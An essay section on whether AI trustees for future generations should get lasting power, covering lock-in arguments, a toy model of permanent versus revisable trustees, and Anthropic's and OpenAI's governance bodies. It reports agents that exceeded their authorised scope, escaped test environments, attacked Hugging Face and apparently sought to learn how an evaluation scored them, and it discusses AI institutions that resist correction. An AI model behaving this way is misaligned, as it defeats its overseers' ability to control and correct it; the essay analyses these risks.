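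Developers have acknowledged the problem. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra 6.2 has since come out. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the July incident. This increase in effort does not show that newer agents keep to their instructions.

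METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This is a worrying precedent for AI trustees, because an agent that pursues a good score may do things its operators never intended. If a developer rewarded an AI trustee for winning a parliamentary committee's approval, the trustee might similarly learn to influence the committee instead of serving future people.

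The incidents do not show how often agents exceed their authority, because nobody has published a count of all the tasks in which they could have done so. The agents could also act on computer systems, whereas a proxy that only writes advice has fewer ways to cause harm. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against giving an AI proxy a vote or control of a fund than against letting it comment on a bill. Developers and others disagree about how serious the wider risk is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down after the incidents, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that President Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea.

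For now, living people can easily correct an AI adviser. Its operator can change its instructions, switch to another model or stop using it. But this also makes the adviser less independent than many human proxies. A minister who disliked an AI proxy's warnings about public debt could have its instructions rewritten in an afternoon, whereas Hungary's governing coalition needed a two-thirds majority and a new constitution to weaken the ombudsman for future generations.

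## Should an AI trustee be given lasting power?

Ministers who can easily rewrite an AI adviser's instructions can also silence its warnings. One remedy is to give the system powers that no minister can withdraw, so that it keeps protecting future generations whoever wins the next election. If nobody else can withdraw those powers either, the result is lock-in, where a set of values or an institution is so secure that later generations cannot practically change it. Later majorities have usually managed to change the constitutions they inherited, but an AI trustee might be much harder to change.

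### How AI could make values permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that such permanence will become possible in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They make three claims.

1. People could store detailed values and copy them without loss.
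2. People could build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These are claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution they could not later change.

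The first claim relies partly on error correction. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a computer that keeps three copies and goes with the majority will get the digit wrong about three times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. Storing copies in many places would also protect the data from an earthquake or a fire. But values need interpreting as well as storing, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and later people could restart it from its original state whenever a new case came up.

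Even a perfect copy can misread its instructions. Suppose the founders tell a trustee to preserve democracy, and centuries later it must decide whether digital copies of people may vote. Its answer will depend on what "democracy" and "person" mean by then. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a stored judge might reach different verdicts depending on the order in which it heard the arguments. They propose restarting many copies, briefing each one differently and letting them debate. That should remove some arbitrary verdicts, but if the founders never had a view on the question, the copies cannot discover one by agreeing with each other. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) objects more broadly that any set of human values is incomplete when designers write it into a system, and that the system may outlast the moral understanding behind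 it.

The second claim is uncertain because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, as the agents that left their test environments in 2026 showed. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem because it would need only human-level systems, could test them slowly and expensively, and could stop competitors from using less reliable ones.

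A system that starts with the right goals may still drift away from them, because it has to keep learning about a changing world and its values may not be separate from the rest of what it learns. Proposed remedies include resetting systems to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and taking majority votes. Votes work well against random errors. If each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority will drift only 2.8% of the time. But if one persuasive argument misleads all three, voting doesn't help. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could respond by refusing to consider such arguments, or even by halting philosophy and technology entirely. This would keep its values stable but prevent it from finding out if they were wrong.

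The third claim is that a dominant institution could use AI to keep rivals from replacing it. Invasions, coups and successors with new ideas have ended most regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. But AI systems need not age or change sides, and an institution with unrivalled power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a competitor. The institution would first have to become dominant, though. The United States and China, for example, would need to agree on it, or one would need to defeat the other. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Each side would then have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in the design.

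They are much more confident about millions of years on Earth than about trillions of years in space, where an alien civilisation might intervene. Holden Karnofsky has used lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". No institution of this kind has existed, so the evidence consists of engineering arguments and historical analogies. But a trustee would not have to last a million years to matter, since one that lasted 200 years would govern everyone born in 2150 for their whole lives.

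### Protection from neglect and from correction

A permanent post would have protected Hungary's ombudsman from the governing coalition. But permanence prevents ministers from intervening whether they want to neglect the future or have found a mistake.

Suppose the great powers of 1750 had built a permanent trustee. Most of them allowed slavery in their colonies, and almost nobody in government thought women should vote. A trustee that preserved their values would have blocked abolition and women's suffrage, and its founders would have considered that a success.

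Soldiers and officials have sometimes corrected bad governments by refusing to obey them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. That loyalty would help good and bad trustees equally in resisting a coup.

### A toy model of permanence

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A permanent trustee has the right aims with probability p and keeps whatever aims it starts with. A revisable trustee can change once each generation, when people repair wrong aims with probability q and right aims go wrong with probability r.

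Let x be the probability that the revisable trustee has the right aims in one generation. In the next generation the probability is

x(1 − r) + (1 − x)q

After many generations x stops changing, and it settles at q/(q + r). Setting p at 0.7 gives these results.

| Chance of repair (q) | Chance of going wrong (r) | Permanent trustee right | Revisable trustee right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
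| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Revision is the better choice when q/r is greater than p/(1 − p). If p is 0.7, repair must be more than 2.3 times as likely as going wrong, and if p is 0.9, more than nine times. The case for permanence therefore depends heavily on how sure anyone can be about the founders' values. The founders will usually make that estimate themselves, and they may set p too high, as the governments of 1750 might well have done.

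The two kinds of trustee also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. A permanent trustee with p at 0.7 has a 70% chance of always being right and a 30% chance of always being wrong. A revisable trustee that is right 67% of the time will go wrong repeatedly, but later generations will usually get out of each bad period. Someone who especially fears a permanently bad outcome could reasonably prefer the revisable trustee, despite its lower average.

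### When a mistake cannot be repaired

The model assumes that people can recover from every mistake, but extinction is permanent. Suppose that a trustee with the wrong aims has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in each generation, and that one with the right aims never causes it. Suppose also that p stays at 0.7, q at 0.2 and r at 0.05, the values at which revision did better.

| | Humanity survives 100 generations | Humanity survives 1,000 generations |
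|---|---|---|
| Permanent trustee | 81% | 70% |
| Revisable trustee | 82% | 14% |

The permanent and revisable trustees do almost equally well after 100 generations. After 1,000 generations (roughly 25,000 years), the permanent trustee does much better, because the revisable one keeps returning to the wrong aims and taking the same risk.

This is a strong argument for permanence if its assumptions hold, but they favor permanence. A trustee with excellent aims could still cause a disaster through ignorance. Later generations might also learn to make bad periods less dangerous, which would stop the revisable trustee's risk from building up. A permanent rule could also forbid only the few actions that might cause extinction and leave everything else open to revision. If the rule worked, humanity would avoid those disasters and still have the right aims 80% of the time in the long run.

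The model's most serious omission is human extinction, but it also leaves out other irreversible losses, such as the loss of a species or an ancient forest. It treats aims as either right or wrong, although later generations may disagree about which are right. It also holds q constant, even though a trustee that controlled what people read could make its own repair less likely.

### Keeping options open

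The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should avoid settling on one set of values for as long as they can. The abolition of slavery shows that a society can be badly wrong about something it takes for granted, and ours has probably made comparable mistakes. He therefore wants a world where many cultures and political systems can experiment and people can leave worse ones for better ones. He sees a paradox here, because some rules would have to be very secure to stop any group from imposing its values on everyone else.

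The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction and permanent collapse to a very low level. It should then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards make changes that it cannot undo. Ord thinks humanity would lose relatively little by waiting. He estimates that even a civilisation that hoped to settle other galaxies would lose access to only about one five-billionth of the reachable universe with each year of delay.

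Critics can reply that delay would do great harm to people alive now. About 60 million people die every year. If a powerful AI trustee could prevent 5% of those deaths, waiting ten years for it would result in 30 million preventable deaths. Waiting is also dangerous if the world remains unsafe, since a 1% risk of extinction per decade adds up to almost 10% over a century. A less careful government might also use the time to build its own permanent trustee.

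Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) weighs delay against the risk of extinction from a utilitarian point of view. He calculates that delay means losing an immense number of possible future lives, but that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His result supports waiting only if waiting makes extinction less likely. Waiting would also do little for a patient who will die next year, and many people would give her more weight than Bostrom's calculation does.

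The strongest answer to the argument from present deaths is that most of the benefits don't require permanent power. An AI system can help find a cure while its operators can still switch it off. Delaying a grant of permanent power is harder to defend when the danger is that a rival will lock in its own power, because an adviser that its operators can switch off cannot prevent that.

### Designs between advice and permanent control

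A government could give an AI trustee some power without making it permanent. The table applies four designs to the Finnish nuclear repository.

| Design | What the system could do at Olkiluoto | Who could correct it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Comment on Posiva's safety case | Ministers, by ignoring it | Ministers can ignore good advice too |
| Narrow mandate | Halt burial if sensors detect a leak | STUK or a court, by lifting the halt | It cannot act on dangers outside its mandate |
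| Expiry date | Hold that power for 25 years | Parliament, by not renewing it | Protection may lapse when people most need it |
| Amendment by later people | Hold that power until two successive parliaments vote to change it | Later majorities | It gives way if most voters want to neglect the future |

A narrow mandate to stop work is usually safer than one to start it, because people can restart work after a false alarm. But stopping can also do harm. While burial is suspended, the remaining fuel has to stay above ground under guard.

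An expiry date would end the AI trustee's power if a distracted parliament failed to renew it, whereas an ordinary repeal requires someone to act. But renewal might become a formality after two or three uneventful terms. A separate body should also write the reports on the trustee's performance, because the trustee could influence the renewal vote if it wrote them itself.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a version of the fourth design in which an institution could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This resembles Thompson's proposal to protect later citizens' control over their own decisions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their version might require some of the same methods as locking in more specific values. For example, to know whether a vote had authorised a change, the trustee would have to judge who was entitled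 to vote and whether the count was honest. Those judgements might give the trustee more power than the mandate does.

A legal right to amend is also worthless if nobody knows how to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how experts in long-term risk leave institutions where urgent work keeps interrupting them, and how within decades those institutions can no longer plan far ahead. If Finland relied on an AI system to interpret corrosion data for 60 years, its parliament could still overrule the system but might have no engineers able to advise it when to do so. In the toy model, losing that expertise could cut the chance of repair from 0.2 to 0.1, which is enough to make the permanent trustee the better option. Paying a human team to repeat some of the system's work would help prevent this loss.

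These designs can be combined. An AI trustee could have the power to halt one kind of irreversible harm, subject to being overruled by a court, and that power could expire after 25 years. This would give later people some protection without requiring them to trust the founders about anything else. Broad permanent power would require much greater confidence in p.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

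A company would have to build the AI trustee, and the company's directors would oversee how staff trained it. Two of the leading developers have each given a separate body some control over who their directors are.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public sale of shares. The Trust has five seats, for trustees with no financial stake in the company.

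Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a purpose and not for particular beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Unlike the grandchildren in a family trust, future generations have no right to sue these trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company they are supposed to check has a say in who joins them.

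The Trust receives advance notice of some major decisions and can respond by changing directors. But the registration statement gives it no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Under the proposed structure, Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

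The Trust may also have less control over the board majority than it appears to. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of news reports, describes a seven-member board on which the Trust elects three directors. It nominates a fourth, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. If that is accurate, the Trust could not win a board vote without the support of a director whom the founders' side had accepted.

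There is little public evidence that the Trust has changed what Anthropic does. It has chosen directors, but according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October. That left the Trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The writer also complained that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust, which at least gives outsiders a regular statement to examine.

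The Trust is also not permanent. Anthropic has planned for its special stock disappearing or passing to someone outside the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In either case, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That flexibility would allow Anthropic's later leaders to replace or escape the Trust, whether or not it was a good one.

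### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's office, 2025) describes the concessions the office obtained before allowing the company's current structure.

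There is also some evidence that the foundation has used its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models and that its requests for information had held up others. The group notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened. It is also unclear whether the committee knew that agents had escaped earlier tests before they attacked Hugging Face in July. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company.

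Independence is a further problem. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment. So most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warns of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asks outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

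Formal power can also fail when directors try to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

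State officials provide an outside check. California sued OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the claims, and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. But the attorney general answers to living Californians, who have their own stake in the industry. AI investment has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

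### What developers have promised about control

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", the Los Angeles Times reports. This counts against handing the world to a single AI trustee, but it does not settle whether many governments should each give an AI trustee lasting power. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by this promise and explain how it would keep it.

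In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic warns against giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. Anthropic can rewrite the document, so this position will last only as long as the company's leaders want to keep it.
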